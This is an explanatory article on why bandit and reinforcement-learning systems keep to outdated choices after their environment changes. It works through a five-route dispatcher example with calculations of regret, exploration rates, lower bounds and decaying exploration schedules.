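# Rigid behaviour in learning systems: why they keep to outdated choices when conditions change, and what that means for safety

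## What rigid behaviour is

Rigid behaviour is the tendency of a learning system to keep doing what used to be right even after conditions have changed. A learning system is any program that chooses among options and changes its choices based on the results. Examples include programs that set prices, route network traffic or recommend films. Reinforcement learning is the field that studies such programs in general. Bandit theory, named after the "one-armed bandit" of the casino, studies the simplest case, in which the system picks from the same list of options at every step and observes only the reward from the option it picked. Because it gets no information about the other options, one of them can become the best without any sign of this in the system's records.

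### A dispatcher and five routes

Suppose a software dispatcher sends out one van at each step, choosing from five routes, A to E. Route A always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other four give 0. After 10,000 steps, route B starts to give 1, perhaps because roadworks there have ended, and nobody tells the dispatcher. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) uses the same rewards, with any number of options, to prove how badly a standard learning rule can do after a single change.

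The five routes are the dispatcher's options, called actions in reinforcement learning and arms in bandit theory. The reward is what the dispatcher gets from a route. The policy is the rule by which the system picks an option in a given situation. Since the dispatcher always faces the same situation, its policy is simply how often it picks each route. Exploitation means picking the option that looks best on the record so far, while exploration means picking a different one to learn about it. Before the change, every exploratory trip reduces the dispatcher's reward by 1/2, because it gives up A's reward and gets only a reading in return.

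The ε-greedy rule is a simple way to mix the two. The dispatcher first tries each route once. At every later step, it picks a route at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the route with the highest average reward so far. With ε = 0.1, one step in ten is random. The random pick can be any of the five routes, including A, so each route is picked at random once in 50 steps on average.

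### Change points, regret and delay

An environment is non-stationary when the results of its options change over time. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) sets out a common formal model, which divides time into M segments. Each option's reward distribution stays the same within a segment, and the M − 1 boundaries between segments are the change points. If M = 1, nothing changes, and if M equals the number of steps, any option's distribution may change at every step. The dispatcher's environment has two segments and one change point. Four of the five routes have the same reward distribution before and after it. The model allows this because a change point requires only that some option changes, as *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) states.

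Many changes require no response. If route C had gone from 0 to 1/4, A would still have been the best choice, and the dispatcher would have lost nothing by ignoring C. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) therefore measures the difficulty of an environment by how often a different option becomes the best one, which can be much less often than rewards change.

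Regret is the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always choosing the option that is best at that moment. After T steps it is

R(T) = E[ Σ ( m*(t) − m(t) ) ], with the sum running over t = 1, …, T,

where m*(t) is the mean reward of the best option at step t, m(t) is the mean reward of the option the system picked, and E averages over chance. Bandit theorists often call this dynamic regret, because the benchmark moves with the environment. Before the change, the dispatcher with ε = 0.1 loses 1/2 on the 8% of steps when the random draw sends it to B, C, D or E. That makes 0.04 per step and about 400 over the first 10,000 steps. After the change it loses 0.52 per step for as long as A keeps the best average: 0.45 from the nine steps in ten on which it takes A by preference, and 0.07 from random draws that miss B.

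The adaptation delay is the number of steps between a change point and the system's switch to the option that is now best. The delay ends when B becomes the preferred route, so a chance visit to B does not count as a switch. The first chance visit comes after about 50 steps, but the switch comes much later because the dispatcher has already recorded about 200 visits to B, all with a reward of 0. B's average reward cannot reach 1/2 until there are as many ones as zeros. At one visit every 50 steps, this takes 10,000 steps, give or take 1,000. In that time the dispatcher forgoes about 5,200 in reward, more than the 4,600 it earned in the whole period before the change.

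A decline in the preferred route would have been easier to detect. The dispatcher takes A on 92% of steps, so if A had stopped giving rewards, zeros would have appeared in the records almost at once. An improvement in a neglected option produces no such signal. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) describes a learner's commitment to an option as "difficult to break in the presence of unnoticed change".

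An early documented case comes from network routing. In Q-routing, a method that Boyan and Littman published in 1994, each node of a network sends a packet to whichever neighbour has the lowest estimated delivery time. Choi and Yeung, in *Predictive Q-Routing*, describe a "hysteresis problem" in this method. Once congestion has pushed traffic onto a longer path, the nodes stop sending packets down the short one, so their estimates for it stay high even after the congestion clears. In their simulation of a 15-node network with three senders, one sender stopped at step 201 and the shortest path became available again, but Q-routing kept its old policy. Random exploration can help, but packets sent down a poor path lengthen the queues and slow every other packet.

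### The definition

Rigid behaviour is keeping to a policy after a change has made it worse than an available alternative, for longer than would be justified by the evidence the system could have gathered without unacceptable loss or harm. A dispatcher that never found the best route has learned badly but is not rigid, because no change made its route the worse one. The old choice itself need not deteriorate. A yields 1/2 throughout and becomes the worse choice only because B improves. The definition counts the evidence the system could have gathered because otherwise a dispatcher that never looked at other routes could never be called rigid. When a trial can injure someone, no formula settles how much loss or harm is acceptable, and research on safe exploration addresses this problem.

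The dispatcher could test each of the four other routes once every 100 steps. This would cost 2 per 100 steps, or 200 over the first 10,000, which is half of what ε = 0.1 costs. It would reveal B's new payment within 100 steps of the change. Payments in the example contain no noise, so a single 1 from a route that has always paid 0 proves that something has changed, and a few more visits would show whether the change lasts. The evidence therefore justifies a delay of about 100 steps, but the ε-greedy dispatcher takes about 10,000 to switch. It is rigid even though it never stops exploring and records B's new payment about 50 steps after the change.

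Mendelson and Tadmor use "rigidity" more narrowly, for the lock-in of a rule called Explore-Then-Commit, which tests every option a fixed number of times and then uses the best performer permanently. The broader definition also includes delays that eventually end, like the dispatcher's.

### Hard cases

A system that keeps its policy because exploring would lose more than switching would gain is not rigid. For example, if route C rises from 0 to 0.51 for the last 100 steps of the dispatcher's service while B stays at 0, switching to C would gain 0.01 per step, or 1 in total. Two tests of C before the rise would have cancelled that gain.

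*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives a more extreme case. A player tosses one of two coins at each step and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and at each step there is a 99% chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. One toss reveals which kind of coin it is, but by the next step that coin has almost certainly been replaced. The best policy is to always toss the first coin, which earns 99 cents per step on average. Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws a plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest, keeps trying the second coin and earns at most 75 cents per step on average. So a system that never explores can do as well as any system could, even in an environment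 that changes constantly.

Large regret does not prove rigidity either. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) describe a choice between two options. One pays 1 with probability 0.8. The other's chance of paying is either 0 or 1 and may change at random at every step. An oracle that saw each new chance in advance would average 0.9 per step. When the chance changes at nearly every step, no learner can average much more than 0.8, so even the best possible learner has a regret of about 0.1 per step for as long as it runs. It is therefore fairer to compare a learner with what a learner could have achieved than with the oracle.

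The same example shows that it can be unclear what counts as a change. If the second option's chance of paying is redrawn at every step, the option can be described equally well as having a constant 50% chance, and the environment then counts as stationary. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy want two environments that give a system indistinguishable experiences to get the same label. In their 2022 paper they call an environment stationary when its sequence of rewards is exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the sequence would be equally likely. Route B's payments are not exchangeable, since all the zeros come before all the ones. Only changes of this kind, after which recent results predict the future better than old results do, matter for rigid behaviour.

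How much exploration a change justifies is a question with a partial mathematical answer. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, study methods that deliberately keep a policy somewhat random. Write ξ for the distance the best policy moves at a given step and λ for the weight the method puts on randomness. Their upper bound on regret then contains, for each step, the term

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ,

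where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first part is the cost of following the change too slowly and grows as λ shrinks; the second is the cost of needless randomness. The sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so a movement four times as large justifies twice the randomness, and the justified amount falls towards zero as the environment settles. The derivation starts from a simplified optimization problem, and ξ is usually unobservable. It gives the shape of the balance, without a threshold past which a system becomes rigid.

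A system that keeps to an outdated choice because it has no evidence of a change is rigid only if a test with an acceptable loss would have revealed the change. Between the change and the first test of B, the dispatcher's records are the same as they would have been without the change. No rule could do better except by luck, so this delay does not count as rigidity. A dispatcher with ε = 0 never tests B, so its records stay uninformative. It is rigid, because an occasional trip on B, at a loss of 1/2, would have corrected them.

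The case is harder to judge if the operator has closed route B to the dispatcher. The dispatcher alone then can't gather evidence about B or take it. But the larger system, which includes the rules and people that govern the dispatcher, may well be able to do both, if someone could inspect or reopen B without excessive expense or risk. It is better to judge the rigidity of this larger system, because otherwise an operator could make any system count as flexible by forbidding it every alternative.

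The wider boundary also covers frozen models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine their policy) stay fixed after training, whereas a continually learning system keeps updating its parameters while it works. A dispatcher frozen at step 10,000 with A as its choice would take A indefinitely, whatever the reward for B. On its own, it is no longer a learning system. Together with developers who log results and retrain the model every month, it forms a slow learning system, and the adaptation delay runs until the retrained model enters service. Retraining will not help if the logs contain only trips on route A.

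A frozen policy can still respond to its input. If the policy includes the rule "take B when the traffic bulletin reports that B is clear", the dispatcher will switch without learning anything, provided that the bulletin mentions B. Continued learning also does not guarantee that a system adapts. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known systems of the time that learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. Both adapted poorly to local changes in that environment.

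### Failures that look similar

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the process went wrong. Some systems have the wrong objective and do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Others have the right objective and would behave correctly if their beliefs were perfect. Rigid behaviour belongs in the second group, because the dispatcher switches to B at the next step once it has the true payments. A dispatcher that competently pursues the wrong goal, for example because its reward counts kilometres driven when its owner wanted deliveries, might adapt to changes very quickly, but it would use the same information to find a longer detour.

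Failure on unfamiliar inputs, which Amodei and colleagues discuss as distributional shift, is also a failure of belief. Their example is a cleaning robot that learned its methods in an office and applies them on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous. The dispatcher would face a similar problem after moving to an unfamiliar city. In the five-route case, the dispatcher faces the same five routes before and after the change, and only the payment on one of them differs, so a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data would not detect the change.

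Catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old learning, is nearly the opposite of rigid behaviour. For example, a dispatcher switches to B, loses its estimate for A, and has to relearn A when B closes. Designers have to trade one failure against the other, because discarding old results faster helps a system adapt sooner after a change but also loses knowledge it may need if the old conditions return.

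### Four conditions for adapting

For a system that learns only from its own trials, switching to an option that has become the best depends on four things.

1. The system must try the changed option. A dispatcher with ε = 0 never takes route B again after the first few steps, and neither does one that explored for a while and then stopped.
2. The rules must permit the trial. An operator may have struck B off the list, or a shield, a component that blocks apparently unsafe options before the system can carry them out, may reject it every time.
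3. The new results must outweigh the old ones. Two hundred zeros from before the change hold B's average down long after B has begun to pay. Mendelson and Tadmor call this effect belief inertia.
4. The learner must still be able to learn. A frozen model fails here by design. A neural network can also fail here with its learning switched on, through loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn new things after long training.

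If any one of these conditions fails, the dispatcher stays on route A, and fixing one may not fix the others. Raising the exploration rate doesn't help if the rules forbid the route. The dispatcher with ε = 0.1 is allowed to take B and tries it regularly, but it still prefers A because its old records outweigh the new results. A dispatcher that could see what a rival firm's vans earned on B would not need to send its own van to find out, but it would still need permission to use the route, a way to give that report more weight than two hundred old zeros, and a policy it can still update.

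## Low exploration rates and the delay in noticing a change

The exploration rate determines how long a system takes, on average, to try an option that has improved. Under the ε-greedy rule with K options, the chance of trying a given neglected option is ε/K per step, so the average wait is K/ε steps. With five routes, the dispatcher tries route B about once in 100 steps if ε = 0.05 and about once in 5,000 if ε = 0.001.

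These are averages, and some waits are much longer. The chance that the dispatcher has not visited B after s steps is (1 − ε/K)^s, or roughly e^(−sε/K). One wait in twenty therefore lasts more than three times the average, or 300 steps at the higher rate and 15,000 at the lower one.

### How many trials the dispatcher needs

In the earlier example, payments had no noise, so a single trip could prove that B had changed. Suppose instead that a trip on route A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, while the other four routes pay 1 with probability 0.3. B's probability later rises to 0.7. A single payment from B is then only weak evidence of the change, because B already paid on three trips in ten before it.

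The gap Δ between A and B is 0.2 both before and after the change. The dispatcher knows A's average well, so it can rank the two routes correctly once it knows B's average to within half the gap, or 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of trials that is always enough. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by x or more is at most 2e^(−2nx²). Setting x = Δ/2 and allowing an error probability of δ gives

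n = 2 ln(2/δ)/Δ².

For Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 trials. The dispatcher needs 18,500 steps to collect them at one trial per 100 steps, and 925,000 steps at one trial per 5,000.

The number of trials depends far more on the size of the gap than on the level of confidence. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials, whereas cutting the error probability from 5% to 0.5% increases the trials only from 185 to 300. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it covers every distribution between 0 and 1. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, the normal approximation gives at most about 96 trials, which would roughly halve the delays. But the calculation ignores belief inertia, which can lengthen the delay.

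### What exploration costs while nothing changes

Before the change, four out of five random picks send the van down a worse route and lose 0.2 on average. Exploration therefore loses an average of 0.16ε per step. After B improves, the dispatcher loses about 0.2 on every step until it switches. The table compares the two losses over a run of a million steps, assuming 185 trials are required.

| Exploration rate ε | Average wait for one trial of B | Steps needed for 185 trials | Cost of exploring for a million steps without a change | Loss from one improvement in B before the switch |
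|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 9,250 | 16,000 | 1,850 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 18,500 | 8,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 92,500 | 1,600 | 18,500 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 925,000 | 160 | 185,000 |

Dividing the exploration rate by ten divides the loss from exploring by ten and multiplies the loss from a change by ten. The loss in the bottom row assumes that B improves early enough for the whole delay to fit into the run. If the designers know that one such change will come, they can minimise the total loss by setting ε to about 0.034, where each of the two losses is about 5,400.

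Suppose instead that only one run in a hundred contains an early improvement of this kind. The best exploration rate is then about 0.0034, and the dispatcher will take about 270,000 steps to notice an improvement. If the designers had good reason for their estimate, this dispatcher is not rigid, because the expected loss from exploring more would have exceeded the gain from faster detection. Whether a low exploration rate makes a system rigid therefore depends on how often its environment changes and how much the system loses by missing a change.

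### Why a decline shows sooner than an improvement

With ε = 0.05, the dispatcher takes route A on 96% of steps. It needs about 193 steps to collect 185 new results from A and 18,500 steps to collect as many from B. With ε = 0.001, it needs about 185 steps for A and 925,000 for B. At the lower exploration rate, the dispatcher therefore detects a decline in A slightly sooner but takes fifty times as long to detect an improvement in B.

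A decline in A also triggers a search for a replacement. Once A's average has fallen below that of another route, the dispatcher takes the other route on nearly every step and soon learns how good it is. An improvement in B doesn't trigger a search or lower the dispatcher's average reward, so an operator who monitors that figure sees no sign of a problem.

Noise accounts for only part of the delay. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the loss from estimating an option's current reward from the loss from monitoring options that may improve while the learner is not choosing them. Less noise reduces the 185 trials needed, possibly to one, but the learner still waits K/ε steps for each trial.

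### Exploration by upper confidence bounds

Some methods choose their trials by a rule instead of at random. The best-known family is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. A UCB method gives each option a score that combines its average reward with a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest score. For rewards between 0 and 1, the version called UCB-1 tries every option once and then uses the score

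average reward + √(ξ ln t / N),

where t is the current step, N is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and ξ is a constant such as 1/2. An option with few trials has a large bonus. The bonus also grows slowly while the learner ignores the option, so UCB-1 never abandons any option for good.

UCB-1 returns to poor options less and less often. It tries a worse option roughly when the bonus makes up for the gap Δ, so by step t it has tried that option about ξ ln t/Δ² times. With ξ = 1/2 and a gap of 0.2, that is about 115 trials by step 10,000 and about 170 by step one million. UCB-1 tries the option about once every 800 steps around step 10,000, and about once every 80,000 steps around step one million.

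UCB-1 is very efficient when conditions do not change. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no consistently good policy can achieve slower growth.

### Garivier and Moulines's lower bound

That efficiency has a drawback if the world may change. Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that a learner with very low regret in a stable world must have high regret in some world with a hidden change. They published a revised version in 2011 as *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*.

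The proof compares two worlds. In the stable one, route A is always best and B is worse by Δ. Let n be the average number of times the learner tries B in T steps of this world. To build the changing world, divide the T steps into blocks of length τ and choose one block at random. During that block, B's mean reward is higher than A's by h. The two worlds are otherwise identical.

1. Only trials of B can reveal the change. Each trial during the altered block provides an average amount of evidence α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between B's old and new reward distributions. This is a standard measure of how quickly observations tell two distributions apart. In the stable world the learner makes nτ/T trials of B per block on average, so it can expect about αnτ/T of evidence.
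2. With little evidence, the learner must behave much as it would have done in the stable world. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event in the block shifts by at most √(αnτ/(2T)), averaged over the possible blocks. Apart from its few routine trials, the learner can therefore spend at most that fraction of the block on B.
3. On every other step of the block it loses at least h. Its expected regret is therefore at least about hτ(1 − √(αnτ/(2T))).
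4. A very short block costs little even if the learner misses it completely, and a very long one gives the learner time to notice. The bound is largest at τ = 8T/(9αn). The learner then misses at least a third of the block and loses at least about 8hT/(27αn).
5. In the stable world, each trial of B costs Δ, so n is at most the stable regret divided by Δ.

Putting the last two steps together gives

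R(change) ≥ C · T / R(stable), with C proportional to hΔ/α.

The argument applies to UCB-1 and the noisy dispatcher, where α is about 0.34 when B's chance of giving a reward rises from 0.3 to 0.7. UCB-1 tries B about 170 times in a million stable steps and loses about 35 units of reward by doing so. In the most damaging block, which lasts about 15,000 steps, it loses at least about 1,000 units on average. The block's position is random, so this result doesn't require an opponent who watches the learner to time the change. However, the block's length does depend on how often the learner tries B.

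The published constants differ. The 2008 version gives C = 32hΔ/(27α). In the 2011 version, Garivier and Moulines state the theorem with 2/3 in place of 32/27, but their proof gives 16/27, multiplied by factors smaller than one. Substituting the proof's block length into its inequality gives 8/27, as in step 4, before multiplying by any such factors. These differences change the size of the guaranteed loss but not how it grows with T.

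Because the product of the two regrets is at least CT, a policy whose stable regret grows like log T, as UCB-1's does, must have regret that grows at least like T/log T in some changing world. For a million steps, T/log T is about 72,000 (using the natural logarithm), compared with 1,000 for √T. The bound also means that the two regrets cannot both be smaller than √(CT), so no policy can achieve growth slower than √T in both worlds.

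The ε-greedy table has the same structure, because its last two columns have the same product in every row. That product is about 30T, whereas C for the noisy dispatcher is only about 0.035. The theorem describes how the two losses trade off over long runs, but it is too loose to use for setting a particular system's exploration rate.

According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, a learner should check an option that looks poor on the order of once every √(KT/Υ) steps, where K is the number of options, T is the number of steps and Υ is the number of change points. For five routes, a million steps and one change, this is about once every 2,200 steps. Near the end of such a run, UCB-1 checks only about once every 80,000 steps. Adding a change detector does not remove the problem, since the detector can only test results that the learner has collected.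 Methods that use detectors therefore usually add regular trials of every option.

### A simulation with two changes

Garivier and Moulines also ran UCB-1 on three options for 10,000 steps. The options initially gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. At step 3,000 the third option's probability rose to 0.9, and at step 5,000 it fell back to 0.4. UCB-1 reacted very quickly to the rise, but after the fall it took a very long time to play the first option again.

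UCB-1 was quick to find an improvement in a neglected option and slow to respond to a decline in the one it was using, which seems to contradict the asymmetry described above. The quick response is mostly due to the improvement coming early. By a rough calculation from the UCB-1 formula, the learner had tried the third option about 200 times by step 3,000 and was still returning to it every few dozen steps. Garivier and Moulines point out that the option's confidence interval was still very loose. After the rise, each good result increased the option's average by more than it reduced the bonus, so UCB-1 kept choosing it. If the same rise had come at step one million, UCB-1 would have been trying the option only about once in 20,000 steps.

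UCB-1 responded slowly for a different reason. It recorded the third option's poor results immediately after step 5,000, but it averages all of an option's results, and nearly 2,000 of them came from the period when the option yielded 0.9. Even if UCB-1 had chosen the third option on all of the remaining 5,000 steps, that option's average would have been above 0.53 at the end, compared with 0.5 for the first option. The uncertainty bonuses make it switch somewhat sooner, but they are small after so many trials. The slow response is a case of belief inertia, so the simulation provides little evidence about the lower bound, which concerns changes that a learner fails to observe.

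Two variants of UCB recovered much faster. Discounted UCB gives recent results more weight, and sliding-window UCB ignores results older than a fixed number of steps. But Garivier and Moulines tuned both to the length of the run and the number of changes, which an operator may not know in advance. In a second experiment, the reward probability of one of two options rose and fell smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9, and UCB-1 failed to identify which option was currently better.

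### The same trade-off without noise

Garivier and Moulines's argument gives no useful bound if rewards have no noise. One trial can then prove that an option has changed, so α is infinite and C is zero. Zhang covers this case with a different proof.

In Zhang's example, the usual option always gives a reward of 1/2 and the K − 1 others give 1/2 − Δ. One of the others may rise to 1/2 + Δ at some step and stay there. The learner knows all this in advance, except whether a change will happen, when, and to which option. Until it tries the changed option, it observes exactly what it would have observed if nothing had changed, so it makes the same choices.

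This allows a simple count of the delay. Suppose d steps pass without a trial of B. A change at the start of that gap stays hidden for d steps, a change one step later for d − 1, and so on. Added up over all possible starting points, the delays come to d(d + 1)/2. Doubling the length of a gap therefore roughly quadruples its contribution, and a learner that makes few trials cannot avoid long gaps. Zhang's resulting bound, which applies when stable regret is not very high, is

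R(change) ≥ Δ²(K − 1)(T − 1) / (8(R(stable) + Δ(K − 1))).

A simple policy comes within a constant factor of the best possible trade-off. It tries the other options at random with a small probability until it finds one that has improved, and then stays with that one. With five routes, a gap of 0.2, a million steps and the dispatcher's exploration rate of ε = 0.001, the policy's stable regret is 160. Zhang's results imply that its worst-case regret after a change is between about 124 and 1,160. The loss in the noisy case was about 185,000 because the dispatcher needed 185 trials to be sure.

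Zhang also compares learners that know how much the rewards may vary over time with learners that do not. For every policy without this information, there is some environment where its regret is at least (T/K)^(1/4)/128 times the informed benchmark. The result matters for theory, but because of the 128, it guarantees a loss only when T is more than about 270 million times K.

### Doing well against two benchmarks

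A designer who doesn't know whether conditions will change might want a policy that does well either way. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) studies a version of this problem. Static regret compares the learner with the best single option over the whole run. Dynamic regret is the kind used so far.

The two benchmarks require different exploration rates. If we ignore the number of options, a learner generally needs a rate of about √(S/T) to track S − 1 changes over T steps, but a rate above 1/√T can raise static regret above the lowest achievable level. For a million steps and 99 changes, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001.

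Qian and Wei found that one algorithm can nevertheless achieve the best order of growth on both measures if rewards have no noise, the learner knows S, and the environment's changes are fixed in advance. Exploration above 1/√T may gain back the reward it loses, because a learner that finds a neglected option after it becomes good can earn more than the best fixed option does during that period. A learner that explores very little misses out only if a neglected option becomes good.

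They illustrate this with two options and a run of T steps divided into √T stretches of √T steps each. A run of a million steps has 1,000 stretches of 1,000 steps. A learner that explores at a rate of T^(−1/4), or about 0.03, loses about 16 units of reward per stretch by exploring and finds an improvement after about 32 steps on average. The improved option then earns 1/2 more per step than the usual one. By Qian and Wei's bound, exploration gains more reward than it loses if the improvement lasts longer than about 63 steps. The learner can't predict which stretches will contain an improvement, but over many stretches it can learn how often to explore.

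The method fails if the environment reacts to the learner. For example, a rival might offer a discount on route B and withdraw it as soon as the dispatcher's van appears. The dispatcher then takes losses from searching and never gets the discount. Qian and Wei proved that in such an environment, static regret multiplied by dynamic regret must be at least of order ST, much like the product in Garivier and Moulines's bound.

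Their positive result is consistent with that earlier bound. In a stable world, static and dynamic regret are the same, and the algorithm guarantees only regret of order √T, apart from the factor for the number of options, rather than the log T that UCB-1 achieves.

### When the bound weakens

The lower bound depends on one option improving while everything the learner normally observes stays the same. In many real environments, changes are more visible than that.

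Suppose snow slows every route in the city. The dispatcher sees the effect on route A within a few hundred steps and can then test the other routes again. It doesn't need to keep checking B until then, because the slowdown also shows up on A, its preferred route. *Efficient Change-Point Detection* cites a proof by Mukherjee and Maillard (2019) that regret can again grow only logarithmically if every change point alters all options significantly. But a learner designed on that assumption has no safeguard against missing an improvement in B alone.

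Logarithmic regret is also possible if rewards can only fall, according to work by Seznec and colleagues (2020) cited in the same paper. A music service might face this situation if listeners gradually tire of every song. Neglected songs never become more popular, so the learner can watch for declines in the songs it plays and needs no extra trials of the others.

Outside signals can help even when only B changes. In Garivier and Moulines's proof, all evidence about B comes from trips on B. If a traffic bulletin adds an amount of evidence s at every step, a change can stay hidden for at most on the order of 1/s steps, however long the run is.

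Even a very weak signal of this kind can provide more evidence than rare exploration. For example, an indicator that shows "clear" on 50% of steps before B improves and 52% afterwards provides about 0.0008 of evidence per step. The dispatcher with ε = 0.001 gets only about 0.00007 per step from its own trips on B, less than a tenth as much. However, to use the indicator, the dispatcher must receive it as an input, and its designers must know that it is related to route B.

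## Exploration schedules fixed in advance

So far the dispatcher has explored at a constant rate. Many designers instead start with a high rate and lower it step by step. They follow an exploration schedule, a rule fixed in advance for how much the system explores at each stage. *RBED* (2019) points out that the usual exponential decay ignores feedback from the environment. Under such a schedule, the dispatcher's exploration rate at step 10,001 is the same whether or not route B has just improved.

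### Why designers reduce exploration

In a stable world, a constant exploration rate becomes pure waste. The dispatcher with ε = 0.1 still loses 0.04 per step after thousands of trips have confirmed that A is best. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, call it "the obvious fix" to let ε go to zero as the estimates become more accurate. They proved that regret then grows only logarithmically if

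ε = min(1, cK/(d²t)),

where K is the number of options, d is a number no larger than the gap between the best option and the second best, and c is a large enough constant, for example one above 5.

In the noisy version of the dispatcher's problem, where the gap is 0.2, this means 625 random steps followed by ε = 625/t. Exploring this way loses about 840 over a million steps, compared with 16,000 at a constant ε of 0.1.

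For some learning methods, there is a second reason to reduce exploration over time. SARSA, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming the system will keep behaving as it does now, including its random moves. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a small example in which the better of two actions leads to a place where a wrong move brings a large loss. Without exploration, that action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If half of all moves are exploratory, their values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, which makes the other action the better one. A SARSA learner that never stops exploring can therefore settle on the wrong policy.

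Singh and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, SARSA converges to the best policy if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation it keeps meeting and its share of exploratory choices falls to zero. Setting the exploration rate ε to c/n, where n is the number of visits to the situation and c is between 0 and 1, meets both conditions. They also note that the learner adapts more slowly as a result.

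Exploration can also fall over time when designers don't set the schedule themselves. In *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress* (2019), a bandit algorithm chose the exploration rate, ε, while another system learned to play video games. The bandit generally chose high values early and low values later, though the way ε changed over time differed a lot from game to game.

All these arguments assume that what the system has learned stays true. Auer and colleagues' proof requires each option's expected reward to stay constant. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi describe this assumption as "often violated in practical settings" in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014). If B improves at step 10,000, the dispatcher's estimate for B becomes wrong, but the schedule keeps lowering ε as if the estimate were still becoming more accurate.

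### Common schedules on the five routes

In the version without noise, route A gives a reward of 1/2, the other routes give 0, and B's reward rises to 1 after step 10,000. The table shows how soon the dispatcher can expect to try B again under six rules. The last two columns give the number of steps after the change until the expected number of tries of B reaches one.

| Schedule | Loss from exploring in the first 10,000 steps | Expected tries of B in the 10,000 steps after the change | Steps to one expected try, change at step 10,000 | Steps to one expected try, change at step 1 million |
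|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try each route 20 times, then commit | 40 | 0 | never | never |
| ε = 1/t | 4 | 0.14 | 1.47 million | 147 million |
| ε = 1/√t | 80 | 17 | 506 | 5,006 |
| ε = 0.9985^t | 270 | 0.00004 | never | never |
| Same decay, with a floor of 0.01 | 300 | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| Constant ε = 0.1 | 400 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

**Explore first, then commit.** The dispatcher tries each route 20 times and takes A from step 101 onwards. It never tries B again, so after the change it loses 1/2 on every step. A longer test phase helps only if it is still running when B improves, and Mendelson and Tadmor show that a single change just after the test phase can leave any rule of this kind committed to the wrong choice.

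Commitment can still work if the changes follow a fixed pattern. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) covers rewards that depend on a hidden state, which evolves by fixed but unknown linear rules. The learner first estimates those rules and then commits to a whole sequence of actions, and its regret grows roughly like T^(2/3). A dispatcher could do something similar if B opened and closed on a regular timetable, but it would keep following its old plan if the timetable changed.

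With **ε = 1/t**, the expected number of tries of B between step 10,000 and step T is the sum of 1/(5t), which is about (1/5) ln(T/10,000). This reaches one when T is 10,000 × e⁵, or about 1.48 million, and two when T is about 220 million. The sum has no upper limit, so the dispatcher is certain to try B again eventually, and the schedule meets the requirement to keep trying every option. But the chance that the dispatcher has not done so by step T falls very slowly, as about (10,000/T)^(1/5). Half of all such dispatchers will have tried B by about step 320,000, while one in ten will still not have tried it by step one billion, and the average wait is infinite.

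A larger constant shortens the delay, but the delay still grows with the age of the system. With noisy rewards and ε = 625/t, the dispatcher needs about 34,000 steps to collect 185 trials of B if the change comes at step 10,000, and about 3.4 million if it comes at step one million. In both cases the delay is about 3.4 times the time the dispatcher had run before the change.

**Exponential decay to zero.** In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020), ε started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.9985 each time the traffic signal chose an action. A dispatcher on this schedule would make about 667 random choices in total, however long it ran, because 1/(1 − 0.9985) is about 667. By step 10,000, ε would be about 0.0000003, and the dispatcher would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of ever trying B again.

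**Decay to a floor.** With a floor of 0.01, the dispatcher tries B about once in 500 steps, no matter when the change comes. It also keeps losing 0.004 per step indefinitely, which is the waste that decay was meant to remove. In the long run, a floor is a low constant exploration rate, with the delays described in the previous section. The heavy exploration at the start can add to the delay, because it leaves about 150 zeros on B's record, and at one visit every 500 steps these take about 76,000 steps to balance. The dispatcher with a constant ε of 0.1 has about 200 zeros to balance but needs only about 10,000 steps.

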